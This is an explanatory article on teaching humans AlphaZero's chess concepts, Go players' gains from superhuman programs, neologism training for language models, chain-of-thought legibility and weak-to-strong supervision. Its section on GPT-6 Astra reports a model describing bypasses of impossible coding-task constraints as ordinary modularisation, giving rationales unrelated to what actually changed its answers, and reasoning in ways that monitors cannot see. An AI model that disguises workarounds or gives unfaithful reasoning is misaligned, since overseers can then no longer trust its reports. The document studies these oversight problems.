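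To choose starting positions, they compared two versions of AlphaZero that differed by 75 Elo points, a gap at which the stronger version should score about 61 percent against the weaker. They kept positions from AlphaZero's games where the two versions disagreed about the best move. A concept that explains the stronger version's choice in such a position probably emerged late in training, after AlphaZero had learned the basics.

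Once the researchers have a direction for a concept, they search for other positions where that direction satisfies the same inequalities. They call these positions the concept's prototypes. Each prototype can serve as a chess puzzle, with AlphaZero's move as the solution.

In one prototype, White's queen and rooks are lined up against a weakened Black king, and most players would continue the attack with a capture. AlphaZero instead moves the queen away and starts regrouping its pieces on the other side of the board. The plan is slow and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only one that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

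### An earlier AlphaZero as the first pupil

Schut and colleagues require a concept to be teachable, so they tried teaching each candidate to an earlier version of AlphaZero before showing any to people. For each concept, they used the latest version from training whose top move matched the finished network's in fewer than 20 percent of the prototypes. That version could play chess but presumably hadn't learned the concept.

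They then split the prototypes at random into a training set and a test set. Training adjusted the pupil to make this sum smaller:

sum over training positions x of KL(π_teacher(x), π_pupil(x))

Each π is a network's list of probabilities for the possible moves. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two lists match and grows as they differ more. Afterwards the researchers counted how often the pupil and teacher gave the same move the highest probability in test positions that the pupil had not been trained on.

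A stronger teacher may improve a pupil with almost any lesson, so the researchers trained other pupils on random positions from AlphaZero's games, also labelled with AlphaZero's play. These pupils learned a concept's test positions more slowly than pupils who studied its prototypes. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, pupils did as well on the concept as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training by self-play.

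Training on the prototypes clearly helped the pupils, but it is less clear that each set taught one particular concept. Pupils trained on prototypes improved more than pupils trained on random positions, even when tested on random positions. The prototypes may have been more instructive in general, since they illustrate decisions that AlphaZero got right only late in training. A stricter control would train a pupil on one concept and test it on another.

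This stage eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates. Schut and colleagues attribute the loss to their rule for choosing a pupil, which requires an earlier network that disagrees with the finished one on most of the prototypes. A candidate could fail because the available pupils already agreed with AlphaZero too often, making the concept too easy for this purpose. The figure therefore does not measure the share of AlphaZero's concepts that nobody could teach.

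### Measuring novelty against human games

The next filter was meant to remove concepts that people already have. Schut and colleagues fed positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games into AlphaZero's network. To compare the activations, they put those from each source into a table with one row per position and computed the table's rank, which is the number of linearly independent rows. For example, a table with rows (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) has rank 2 because the third row is the sum of the other two.

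In layer 19, the human games had a rank of 7,857 and AlphaZero's games had a rank of 8,269. In layer 23, which helps choose the move, the ranks were 6,544 for the human games and 6,771 for AlphaZero's. In the two reported layers between these, the ranks were equal or differed by only 2. The researchers therefore looked for new concepts in layers 19 and 23.

Schut and colleagues treat rank only as an informal proxy for the number of concepts, so the extra 412 directions in layer 19 are not 412 new concepts. Two tables can also have the same rank and share no directions, so rank alone is a poor measure of how much the two kinds of game overlap.

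To score a single concept, the researchers took k of the main directions from each kind of game and tried to rebuild the concept's direction v from them:

novelty = error using human-game directions − error using AlphaZero-game directions

Suppose v is (3, 4), k is 1, the main human direction is (1, 0), and AlphaZero's is (0, 1). A multiple of the human direction can match the 3 but leaves out the 4, while a multiple of AlphaZero's leaves out only the 3. The error is larger with the human direction, so the novelty score is positive. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1 percent of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of every 1,000 original candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

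The score compares AlphaZero's games with human games, which only partly reflect what people know. Grandmasters may know an idea but rarely use it because they think it's bad or seldom get the chance. The comparison also uses AlphaZero's network to process both sets of games, so it leaves out anything people see in a position that the network doesn't represent.

### The grandmasters' results

The four participants were all current or former world champions of some kind, from the top 0.004 percent of ranked players. Each worked on three or four concepts, with a different set for each player, and the study had three phases:

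1. The grandmaster tried to solve four puzzles for each concept.
2. The grandmaster saw the same puzzles again, this time with the lines that AlphaZero's search had found best.
3. The grandmaster tried to solve new puzzles for the same concepts.

The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first and third phases. They never told the players which puzzles belonged together or what any concept was called, so the players had to work out what the examples had in common. They asked the players to summarise their reasoning. They counted a puzzle as solved if the player's answer matched AlphaZero's.

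| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved, though the fourth gained only one puzzle. (The journal article gives that player's gain as 6 percentage points, which fits a score of 7 of 16, but its own count of 7 of 15 makes the gain 9 points.) Their combined score rose 22 percentage points after the lesson, a little under a third of the distance between their first score and a perfect one.

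With so few puzzles, the true gain could be much smaller or larger. Treating each puzzle as an independent trial gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 4 to 40 points. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would be very strong evidence of improvement. But that standard error can't be right for the counts they give. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2, and results this varied imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain is then at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still decent evidence that the players did better after the lesson.

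The results for single concepts are even weaker evidence of what a player learned. A player who learned nothing and always had a 25 percent chance of solving a puzzle would still, for about one concept in ten, solve at least two more of the four puzzles the second time than the first. Likewise, the fall in scores on two concepts doesn't show that a lesson did harm.

### A queen for two lesser pieces

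One grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for one concept before the lesson and two of the four after it. Schut and colleagues present this as a concept people can learn, and they describe two of the puzzles from the first phase.

In the first, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero moved it two squares further along the same diagonal, provoking Black to push a pawn to drive it away. The bishop then retreats to the square the grandmaster chose. The only difference is that Black's pawn has advanced, which weakens the protection around Black's king. A few moves later, this allows White to give up the queen, which players usually value at 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together. White comes out better and continues developing the other pieces. The same sacrifice would lose if Black's pawn had not moved.

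The second puzzle starts with a quiet queen move. Much later, White pushes a pawn near its own king and lets Black take it. The push gains space and opens the position at a bad moment for Black, although players learn early not to give away material or open lines near their own king. After seeing AlphaZero's line, the grandmaster explained clearly what the queen move was for, and called the pawn push "not natural".

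The two puzzles don't obviously have much in common. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept uses short-term tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term goals, often by improving where the pieces stand, but they say this may not capture it fully and the exact common thread isn't clear. They also linked the concept's direction to those of named human concepts to do with controlling space and recapturing pieces. A player who had read only these descriptions would probably still struggle to find either move. The grandmaster did better at using the concept than anyone, including the researchers, has done at describing it.

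Chess players have long known every idea in these plans, including provoked weaknesses and queen sacrifices. Schut and colleagues conjecture that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in when it applies such ideas. Human players learn which ideas suit which positions, and this training narrows what they consider. AlphaZero formed its own links between ideas and positions. It puts less weight on the value of the pieces than human players do and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. The researchers also suggest that human players adapt to their opponents' weaknesses and tiredness, whereas AlphaZero trained only to play the best move.

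If this is right, the study is mostly about new ways of combining concepts that people and AlphaZero share. Schut and colleagues also count new ways of reasoning over familiar knowledge as superhuman knowledge. An overseer may find new combinations much easier to learn than wholly new concepts, which would give them nothing comparable to start from. For example, a grandmaster who already understands sacrifices needs to learn only that one works in a particular position.

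Scores didn't rise on five concepts, possibly because of the concepts themselves, the puzzles or the lessons. Schut and colleagues mention that the puzzles varied in difficulty and that players may have overthought some of them. The players also had a fixed amount of time, and the researchers suggest that they might have learned more if they could have tried their own moves and seen AlphaZero's replies.

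### Did the players learn the concepts?

The study had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from something other than the concepts. Schut and colleagues say the lesson may simply have prepared the players to look for complex and counterintuitive moves. They think this would affect top players less than others, because top players look for such moves all the time.

That may be so, but a small change of habit could also produce gains of this size. Imagine a player who faces 12 puzzles and ranks the candidate moves in each. AlphaZero's move is the player's first choice in 3 puzzles and second choice in 5. Before the lesson, the player plays their first choice each time and solves 3. In the lesson, the player sees many natural-looking moves turn out to be wrong, so they switch to their second choices and solve 5. The player would improve as much as the third grandmaster did without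 learning anything about any particular concept.

Two controls would help rule this out. Some players could study equally surprising AlphaZero moves unrelated to the tested concepts, and every player could face puzzles on concepts they had not studied. If players improved just as much in these conditions, they must have learned something more general from the lesson. The experiment with earlier versions of AlphaZero had a control like the first, so it was better controlled than the experiment with people.

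The players also solved different puzzles before and after the lesson. Random assignment prevents a systematic advantage, but with four puzzles per concept, one set can easily be harder than the other. If several players had studied the same concept, the researchers could have balanced out the difference in difficulty by giving half of them the two sets in reverse order. They chose to cover more concepts instead, because they couldn't tell in advance which ones people would be able to learn.

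The study also counted only AlphaZero's move as correct. Many chess positions have more than one good move, so a player may lose a point for a move that was just as good. If that happened equally often in both phases, it wouldn't explain the improvement. But players who study AlphaZero's lines may start choosing the kinds of moves it chooses, even where their old choice was just as good. The study can therefore show that players got better at predicting AlphaZero, but someone would have to play out the positions or track the players' results to show that they also got better at chess.

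For an overseer, the grandmasters' comments may matter more than their scores. After seeing AlphaZero's solutions, they called the ideas "clever" and described one as very nice but hard to spot. So they could often appreciate a plan they had failed to find, and approving a plan requires less than inventing one. But the study didn't measure how well they could judge plans. Every solution they saw was AlphaZero's real choice, so a player who admired everything would have made the same comments. The researchers could have tested this by mixing in plausible but bad plans and asking the players to pick them out.

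### What the teachability filter leaves out

Even if the grandmasters had learned all 13 concepts perfectly, we wouldn't know what share of AlphaZero's concepts people can learn. The 13 came from the small fraction of candidates that passed both filters, and nobody gave the rejected candidates to a human.

The filters suited the researchers' aim of showing that people can learn at least some concepts from a superhuman program. Grandmasters have little time, so it made sense to exclude directions that apply to a single position. But the result shows only that such learning is possible under favourable conditions, with the strongest available pupils and concepts that had already proved easy to teach.

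The filter may not have picked the concepts that are easiest for people to learn. The student network in the filter had the same architecture as its teacher, and training could adjust its parameters directly over 50 passes. A concept that such a network learns quickly might require weighing hundreds of small features at once, which a person could hardly do at the board. Another concept might be too abstract for the network to learn from a few prototypes but clear to a grandmaster after one sentence of explanation. Schut and colleagues don't report whether the concepts that networks learned fastest were also the ones people learned best.

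The definition of a concept also excludes any pattern that helps AlphaZero win but can't be taught. Researchers could estimate how many such patterns exist by trying to teach people a random sample of candidates that clearly affect AlphaZero's play, including ones the filter rejected. The method for finding concepts looks for a single concept behind each plan, so it may miss concepts that only work in combination.

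### Go players after AlphaGo

Go professionals have spent years learning from programs far stronger than any human. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* gives AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, an Elo rating of 5,185 and says no human has passed 3,900. By the usual Elo formula, a player rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against it.

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that Go professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to judge the quality of each move, generating 58 billion alternative game patterns in the process. They found that decisions may have improved after superhuman programs arrived, and that the improvement was associated with more moves that nobody had played before. According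 to *AI makes humans better*, a press report reposted on a Go forum, 62 percent of games showed innovative strategies in 2016 and 88 percent in 2018.

Other changes in professional Go might have caused this, but the timing and a comparison group suggest that the programs did. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes research in which the quality of play stayed fairly flat until a free program of this kind came out in early 2017. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and levelled off about two percentage points higher in less than two years. Younger players improved much more than older ones. In another study the paper describes, Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to such programs, didn't improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

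That comparison supplies what the grandmaster study lacked, but it doesn't show what the players learned. A professional can memorise a program's opening moves without knowing why they work. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites research that replayed three centuries of human games and compared the moves with those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Agreement between people and the program increased over time, steeply after 2017, but both copying and real understanding would produce that pattern.

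Good moves that are new to human play are more interesting, because a player who had only memorised old games couldn't have found them. According to the press report, players learned some of the new moves from programs and came up with others themselves. It's hard to tell which are which, because professionals prepare in private, and a program may have shown a player a move before its first appearance in a tournament. A better test would check whether the quality of play also rose in positions that neither the player nor the program could have prepared, such as those deep in a complicated middle game.

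Players can also improve by practicing with a program that has no superhuman concepts. Bilalić and colleagues cite a study of the 1980s in which West German chess players, who had steady access to chess computers, improved more than Soviet players, who didn't. Those computers were weaker than the best humans. A program that is always available and gives immediate feedback is useful at almost any strength, and this kind of practice may also explain some of the gains in Go.

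Top chess players show less benefit from the new kind of program. Bilalić and colleagues analysed more than 11.6 million decisions by elite players, including the top 20 in the world from 1985 to 2021. The quality of their moves mostly rose steadily over the whole period, whatever their age. Only the youngest top players made a marked jump, in the late 1990s, when powerful home computers and the internet arrived. The programs based on neural networks had no significant effect on the best players, at least by 2021. (The article's introduction makes a stronger claim, that the best players improved markedly in the late 2010s as well, but its abstract reports the opposite.)

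This is at odds with what some players say. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in 2019 that AlphaZero had influenced him and that his style had become very different. His style may well have changed without his moves becoming measurably better. The best players also have little room left for improvement, and by 2021 they hadn't had long with the new programs. DeepMind released only 10 of AlphaZero's games in December 2017 and another 200 a year later. Leela Chess Zero, a public program built on the same ideas, appeared in 2018.

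Chess players also had more experience with strong programs before AlphaZero than Go players had before AlphaGo. AlphaGo was the first Go program to beat a top professional, so its games contained a great deal that no human could have taught. Chess players had been training with programs stronger than themselves since the early 2000s. They may already have learned most of what they could from watching a stronger player's moves, and what remained may have been the hardest part to teach by example.

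## New words for machine concepts, and odd words in a model's own reasoning

Chess players have names for recurring patterns, such as forks and pins, so they can discuss a position without listing every piece. AlphaZero's concepts have no such names, and even the researchers who found them struggled to describe them. In their 2025 position paper, Hewitt and colleagues argue that people should coin new words, or neologisms, for machine concepts because existing words tend to misdescribe them.

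An unfamiliar name would remind people to look for differences between a machine's concept and their own, unlike a name such as "sentiment neuron". A useful word also needs the right level of detail. A record of every calculation in AlphaZero would be too detailed to apply to the next game, while "AlphaZero readily gives up material" is too vague to predict which sacrifice it will make. Words that catch on, such as "doomscroll", apply in many situations but are still informative.

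One objection to coining words for machine concepts is that existing words are enough. People often learn new ideas by combining familiar ones in a longer description, and perhaps we can't understand what we can't describe. Hewitt and colleagues reply that existing words may be able to describe any machine concept, but only at length. If English had no word for "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they couldn't form words like "houseboat" and "courthouse".

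If a long description exists, an overseer can learn the concept from it, and the new word only makes the concept easier to use afterwards. If nobody has a description, the word is only a label. For example, an English speaker doesn't understand the Dutch word "gezelligheid" until somebody explains the warmth and cosiness it refers to, or until she has spent enough time in Dutch homes to learn it from experience.

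A label can still help with teaching. Kim and colleagues imagine a talking version of AlphaZero that introduces a concept to a player as "super_chess_37", sets puzzles on it, and answers the player's questions.

### How a model learns a new word

Before a language model's first layer, a table converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, teach a model a word by adding one entry to this table. Their method has six steps:

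1. Add the new word, and start its embedding as a copy of the embedding of an unrelated word, such as "accurate".
2. Freeze all the model's other parameters.
3. Add a request such as "Give me a ~short answer" to each of several hundred questions, where ~short is the new word. Pair each question with an answer that shows the concept and an ordinary answer that doesn't.
4. Adjust the new embedding until the model favours the answers that show the concept.
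5. Ask the model what the word means.
6. Replace the word in the prompt with the model's explanation, and measure whether the model still behaves the same way. This is called plug-in evaluation.

Because everything else stays frozen, the model behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word. The new embedding can only draw on what the network can already do. Training therefore produces a word that elicits a behaviour, and probably can't teach the model an idea it has no means of representing.

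Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, tried the method on another model. In simplified notation, training in step 4 makes this quantity small:

loss = −log σ(β[(c − r) − (c₀ − r₀)]) − log σ(β[c − c₀])

Here c and r are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to the chosen and rejected answers, and c₀ and r₀ are the same quantities for the original model. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and Park and colleagues set β to 0.2. The first term falls as the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The second falls as the chosen answer becomes more likely in absolute terms, so training can't succeed just by making the rejected answer less likely.

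For example, suppose c starts at −100 and r at −80. Nothing has changed yet, so each term is 0.69 and the loss is about 1.39. If training moves c to −70 and r to −90, the terms become −log σ(8) and −log σ(6), and the loss falls to about 0.003.

### Results for familiar concepts

Hewitt and colleagues trained words for seven simple concepts on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google. They had a stronger model write the training answers by following plain instructions, such as "Be as concise as possible." They then tested each word on 100 new questions and calculated how much of the gap it closed between Gemma's usual behaviour and the training answers:

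gap closed = (score with the word − usual score) / (training answers' score − usual score)

Gemma's usual answers averaged 787 words, and the training answers for ~short averaged 90. A word that brought the average down to about 439 would have closed half the gap.

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
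| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The last two columns report plug-in evaluations. The researchers produced the long descriptions by asking Gemma twelve questions about each word and having a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, condense the replies into one instruction. The descriptions therefore don't come purely from Gemma. For the word that made Gemma use "like" a lot, the researchers suspect that Gemini inferred the description from how often "like" appeared in the replies.

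A description can also do well in a plug-in evaluation and still mislead a person. The training answers for the "wrong answers" word were factually wrong, but the description called for vague, unhelpful replies, often "a single, randomly selected word" or a string of random characters. Gibberish counts as a wrong answer, which may be how the description scored 127 percent. But a person who read the description would expect gibberish and might believe a fluent answer with a false date. Plug-in evaluation, like the reconstruction score of a natural language autoencoder, tests whether a description has the right effect on a model, which is easier to achieve than accuracy.

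For concepts people already have, ordinary words seem to work about as well as new ones. Park and colleagues trained their own version of the new word ~short on the model Mistral 7B. It cut the model's average answer from 303 words to 53, and a plain instruction cut it to 55. For answers suited to schoolchildren, their new word ~kidmode closed 69 percent of the gap, and the instruction closed 86 percent. Hewitt and colleagues got a similar result with more specific themes. Their word for references to islands scored 1.89 out of 2, and an English description of the theme scored 1.92.

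New words also don't combine as easily as "house" and "boat". When Park and colleagues asked for an answer that was both ~short and ~kidmode, the answer closed only 23 percent of the ~kidmode gap. Hewitt and colleagues raised the average score for pairs of words from 52 to 76 percent by training each word in several differently phrased requests.

### A "lack" answer

In an informal experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word for single-sentence answers, then asked Gemma for ten synonyms. The reply gave the word a made-up origin, as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and the synonyms included "no", "absence" and "lack".

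The researchers then asked Gemma ordinary questions and added "Give me a lack answer." Its average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The phrase also cut the median answer from Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had never been trained on the new word, from 37 sentences to 4. When asked for a tiramisu recipe with the phrase added, Gemma listed mascarpone, coffee and ladyfingers, and added "Repeat." The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it consistently affects models in a way people wouldn't expect from its meaning.

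"Lack" passes the test of pointing, since anyone can type it and get a shorter answer. But it fails the test of description, because an overseer who heard only that the new word meant "lack" might expect a refusal or an incomplete answer. After seeing three or four answers produced with the word, she could easily predict the next one, because she already has the concept of brevity and only the word for it is new.

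The effect may also be less specific to "lack" than it seems. Gemma's other suggested synonyms for the single-sentence word included "text", which cut the average answer to 17.7 sentences, and "record", which left it at 42.8. The result for "record" shows that an odd request doesn't always shorten the answer, but "text" worked almost as well as "lack" despite having no obvious connection to brevity. A comparison with randomly chosen nouns would show how unusual "lack" is. Google makes both Gemma and Gemini, so similar training may explain why "lack" works on both.

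Some of the other odd synonyms may come from the word that each new word's embedding started from. The researchers started the embedding for ~short from "accurate", and Gemma suggested "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical" as synonyms. They started the embedding for the word that produced "like" from "single", and Gemma suggested "solitary", "lone" and "isolated". If the starting words explain these lists, the lists are weak evidence of what the new words came to mean in training.

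A model may even invent words. When Park and colleagues asked Mistral to describe ~kidmode answers, it occasionally used "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily". It explained "Poornessily" as "making things simple and easy to understand for everyone", which is again a familiar idea. Park and colleagues suspect that the invented words were failed attempts to write "~kidmode", which Mistral got wrong because the word had never appeared in the answers it was trained on.

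### Words for a model's own concepts

New words would be more valuable for concepts that nobody can put into an instruction. In their position paper, Hewitt and colleagues tried this with a Gemma model's own standard for a good answer. They sampled several answers to each question, had Gemma score them, and trained a new word on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring answers, so nobody had to describe what made an answer score well.

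When Gemma was then asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this new sense, it scored them 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when it was asked for "extremely not" good ones. The difference is small, partly because Gemma gives most answers a 4. The examples were more informative. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely not good, Gemma refused on safety grounds, and refusals were often the answers it scored lowest. A person can learn from this that Gemma tends to give refusals low scores, but that is also a familiar idea.

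Hewitt and colleagues later trained a word, "likely", for answers that are more probable under Gemini than a reference answer. This is closer to a machine-only concept, because people have no direct sense of which answers those are. Gemma produced such an answer 67 percent of the time when the prompt used the new word, but only 28 percent of the time when it contained five examples instead.

Much of this success may come from brevity. The researchers trained "likely" together with words for short answers and answers containing numbers, and many of the training answers were both short and likely. Asking for a short answer produced a likely one 72 percent of the time, slightly more often than asking for a likely one did. The researchers point out that Gemma doesn't just shorten its answers, since only 4 percent were short when they asked for likely answers containing numbers. But only 24 percent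 of the answers to that request were likely, though asking for numbers also made the task harder.

The plug-in results in the table cover only the seven simple concepts, so they don't show whether Gemma could explain "likely" in a way that would help a person. The experiments also measured what models did with the new words. To test whether a new word helps people learn a machine-only concept, researchers would need human pupils, as in the chess study.

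### Odd words in written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought. Overseers can read this text to check how a model reached its answer, but sometimes they can't follow it. OpenAI's o3, for example, repeated phrases like "disclaim disclaim illusions" in its reasoning.

A passage can be hard to follow even when it contains no unfamiliar concepts. A model may switch into Chinese partway through an English argument, which a translator can fix. It may shorten its sentences, perhaps because training penalised long reasoning. In one published example, GPT-5.5 wrote "Need follow weird instruction", which is bad English but easy to understand. A word may gradually acquire a private meaning during training, as "lack" seems to mean "short" to Gemma, or a repeated phrase may mean nothing. Only some of the remaining cases, if any,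 would involve an idea the reader doesn't have.

Something like plug-in evaluation could help tell these cases apart. A researcher could replace the odd word with an ordinary phrase and let the model continue. If the model still reached the right answer as often, the phrase probably captured what mattered. If deleting the word made no difference either, the word was probably filler. If every replacement made the model's answers worse, the word might stand for an unfamiliar idea, or the researcher might not have found the right phrase.

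Studies of legibility have mostly addressed the easier question of whether the text looks readable. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses a language model to score reasoning for legibility and for coverage, meaning whether it includes the steps needed to reach the answer. To check the legibility scores, the researchers replaced the explanations in a clear piece of reasoning with increasingly flowery or nonsensical language, and finally with random characters. The scores fell as they should, which shows that the scoring model can detect nonsense, but not that it would detect a familiar word used with a private meaning in a fluent sentence.

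Measurements of illegible reasoning have also been hard to reproduce. The research note *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* describes a rerun of an earlier experiment in which R1, an open reasoning model from DeepSeek, answered difficult science questions. Only the company hosting the model changed. The average illegibility score was 2.30, much lower than in the original experiment, and no answer scored above 5. If the change of host caused the drop, at least some of the original illegibility came from how the model was run and not from concepts it had learned.

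*What counts as illegible reasoning?* also reports that the behaviour was difficult to reproduce in open models and that language models have limits as judges of it. A judge might, for instance, penalise a Chinese phrase that makes sense in context. One commenter discussing the LessWrong post *The unintelligibility is ours* agrees that the strange language is real but says that the examples people see are still cherry-picked. It is therefore hard to say how common such language is.

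A strong judge may also be able to follow reasoning that a weaker overseer can't. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* defines a separate property, weak-to-strong legibility, which a strong model has if weaker models can understand its written reasoning. Testing for it means giving the reasoning to a weaker reader and checking what they can work out from it.

### What OpenAI reported about GPT-6 Astra

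OpenAI ran a test of roughly this kind on GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. A somewhat older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read Astra's chain of thought and answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a substantial decrease in monitorability, which is how well a monitor can infer a model's behaviour from its reasoning. The score combines the share of bad cases the monitor catches with the share of good cases it clears, usually by multiplying them. A monitor that catches 80 percent and clears 90 percent then scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

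The gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol came mainly from how little Astra wrote, rather than from odd vocabulary. Astra's chains of thought were more often empty or nearly empty, which left the monitor less evidence to read. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length, most of the gap disappeared among the longer ones. A weaker reader could therefore still learn a lot from Astra's reasoning when Astra wrote it down. The comparison may slightly favour GPT-5.6 Sol, because its reasoning was in the monitor's own style.

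In the few tests where the wording of a model's reasoning was a problem, the words were ordinary. Some coding tasks were impossible to complete honestly, and Astra often described its workaround as normal code modularisation, while GPT-5.6 Sol more often said openly that it was bypassing the constraint. OpenAI says this isn't necessarily evidence of deliberate concealment. In a set of health questions, the experimenters changed the task in a way that shifted Astra's answers, but Astra gave a rationale in its reasoning that seemed independent of the change. An overseer would understand every word of this reasoning and still get the wrong idea of why Astra answered as it did.

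OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary, seemingly unrelated text. But Astra can do far more than earlier models without writing any reasoning. OpenAI cites UK AI Security Institute tests suggesting that the length of task a model can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI has no current plans to let customers switch Astra's reasoning off, but Astra can still leave steps out of the reasoning it writes.

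The design of future models could make this worse. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, which can pass activations through the same layers several times before the model writes the next word. Several safety experts told Fortune they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending the technique until people can't see a model's reasoning steps at all. OpenAI says it is investigating ways to monitor activations instead. Overseers would then again depend on labels and descriptions of a model's internal states.

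## Using a weak model's labels to draw out a strong model's knowledge

In weak-to-strong supervision, the overseer only has to label examples as well as she can, without reading the model's reasoning or activations. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) with a small language model standing in for the overseer, and later researchers have adopted their design.

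### Three models and a score

Burns and colleagues worked at OpenAI with language models from the GPT-4 family. These models share an architecture and training text but differ enormously in size, so the largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. A "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small member of this family, not GPT-2 itself. For each task, the experiment had three steps:

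1. The researchers trained a small model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels for half of the examples.
2. The weak supervisor labelled the other half, and a large model, the strong student, trained on those labels, mistakes included.
3. For comparison, a second copy of the large model trained on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling, which stands for everything the large model knows about the task.

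They then tested all three models on new examples and calculated the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

This is the same kind of measure as the share of a gap that a new word closed. A student scores 0 if it does no better than its supervisor and 1 if it reaches the ceiling.

### Language tasks, chess puzzles and reward models

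The language tasks were 22 sets of yes-or-no questions on topics such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text. GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. Students recovered more of the gap when either model was larger, and they recovered more than 20 percent of it even with very weak supervisors.

In the chess puzzles, the model read a game as a list of moves and had to give the best next move. Students could recover more than 40 percent of the gap when the supervisor was close to them in size, but they recovered almost nothing from the smallest supervisors. With the same supervisor, larger students recovered less than smaller ones. Some students did worse than the same model without any puzzle training, so learning from the labels had made them lose part of what they knew.

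Burns and colleagues got better chess results by placing two models of intermediate size between the weak supervisor and the strong student. The supervisor labelled puzzles for the smaller of the two, which labelled new puzzles for the larger, which did the same for the student. This helped the largest students most. In early tests, the method helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

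Reward modelling is the closest of the three settings to real oversight. A reward model predicts which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer, and companies use its scores to train their assistants. Students usually recovered about 10 percent of the gap, and almost never more than 20 percent, even when the supervisor was nearly as large. Recovery rose by 10 to 20 percentage points when the student was first trained to predict the text of the answers, without the preference labels. The researchers conclude that current training on human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models unless it is improved.

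### The confidence loss

Plain training rewards the student for copying the supervisor, including its mistakes. Burns and colleagues therefore added a second term, which rewards the student for sticking to its own judgment:

loss = (1 − α) · CE(f, f_w) + α · CE(f, f̂)

Here f is the student's probability of "yes" for an example, f_w is the supervisor's, and f̂ is the student's answer rounded to yes (1) or no (0). CE, the cross-entropy, is smallest when the student's probability matches the target. So the first term pulls the student towards the supervisor's label, and the second towards the answer it already favours. The weight α starts at 0 and rises over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The student presumably learns what the task is before the second term has much effect.

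Together, the two terms give the student a single target, (1 − α)f_w + αf̂. Suppose the supervisor puts the probability of "yes" at 0.4, the student puts it at 0.8, and α is 0.75. The target is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85. Plain training would pull the student down towards 0.4, but the confidence loss moves it up slightly.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. For smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain training. In a few of the most successful cases, the student's answers matched the correct labels more often than they matched the labels it had trained on.

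The second term works the same way whether the student's own answer is right or wrong, so it helps only if the student is usually right when it disagrees with the supervisor. The rounding also uses outside knowledge, because the researchers adjusted the cut-off so that half of each batch counted as "yes", knowing they had balanced the tasks that way. An overseer looking for rare dangerous answers can't assume an even split and may not know the true proportion.

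### What an average hides

None of these methods worked consistently across settings, and an average can hide large differences even within one setting. Suppose a test has equal numbers of questions on two concepts, A and B.

| | Weak supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept A | 70 | 90 | 90 | 1 |
| Concept B | 50 | 60 | 90 | 0.25 |
| Both together | 60 | 75 | 90 | 0.5 |

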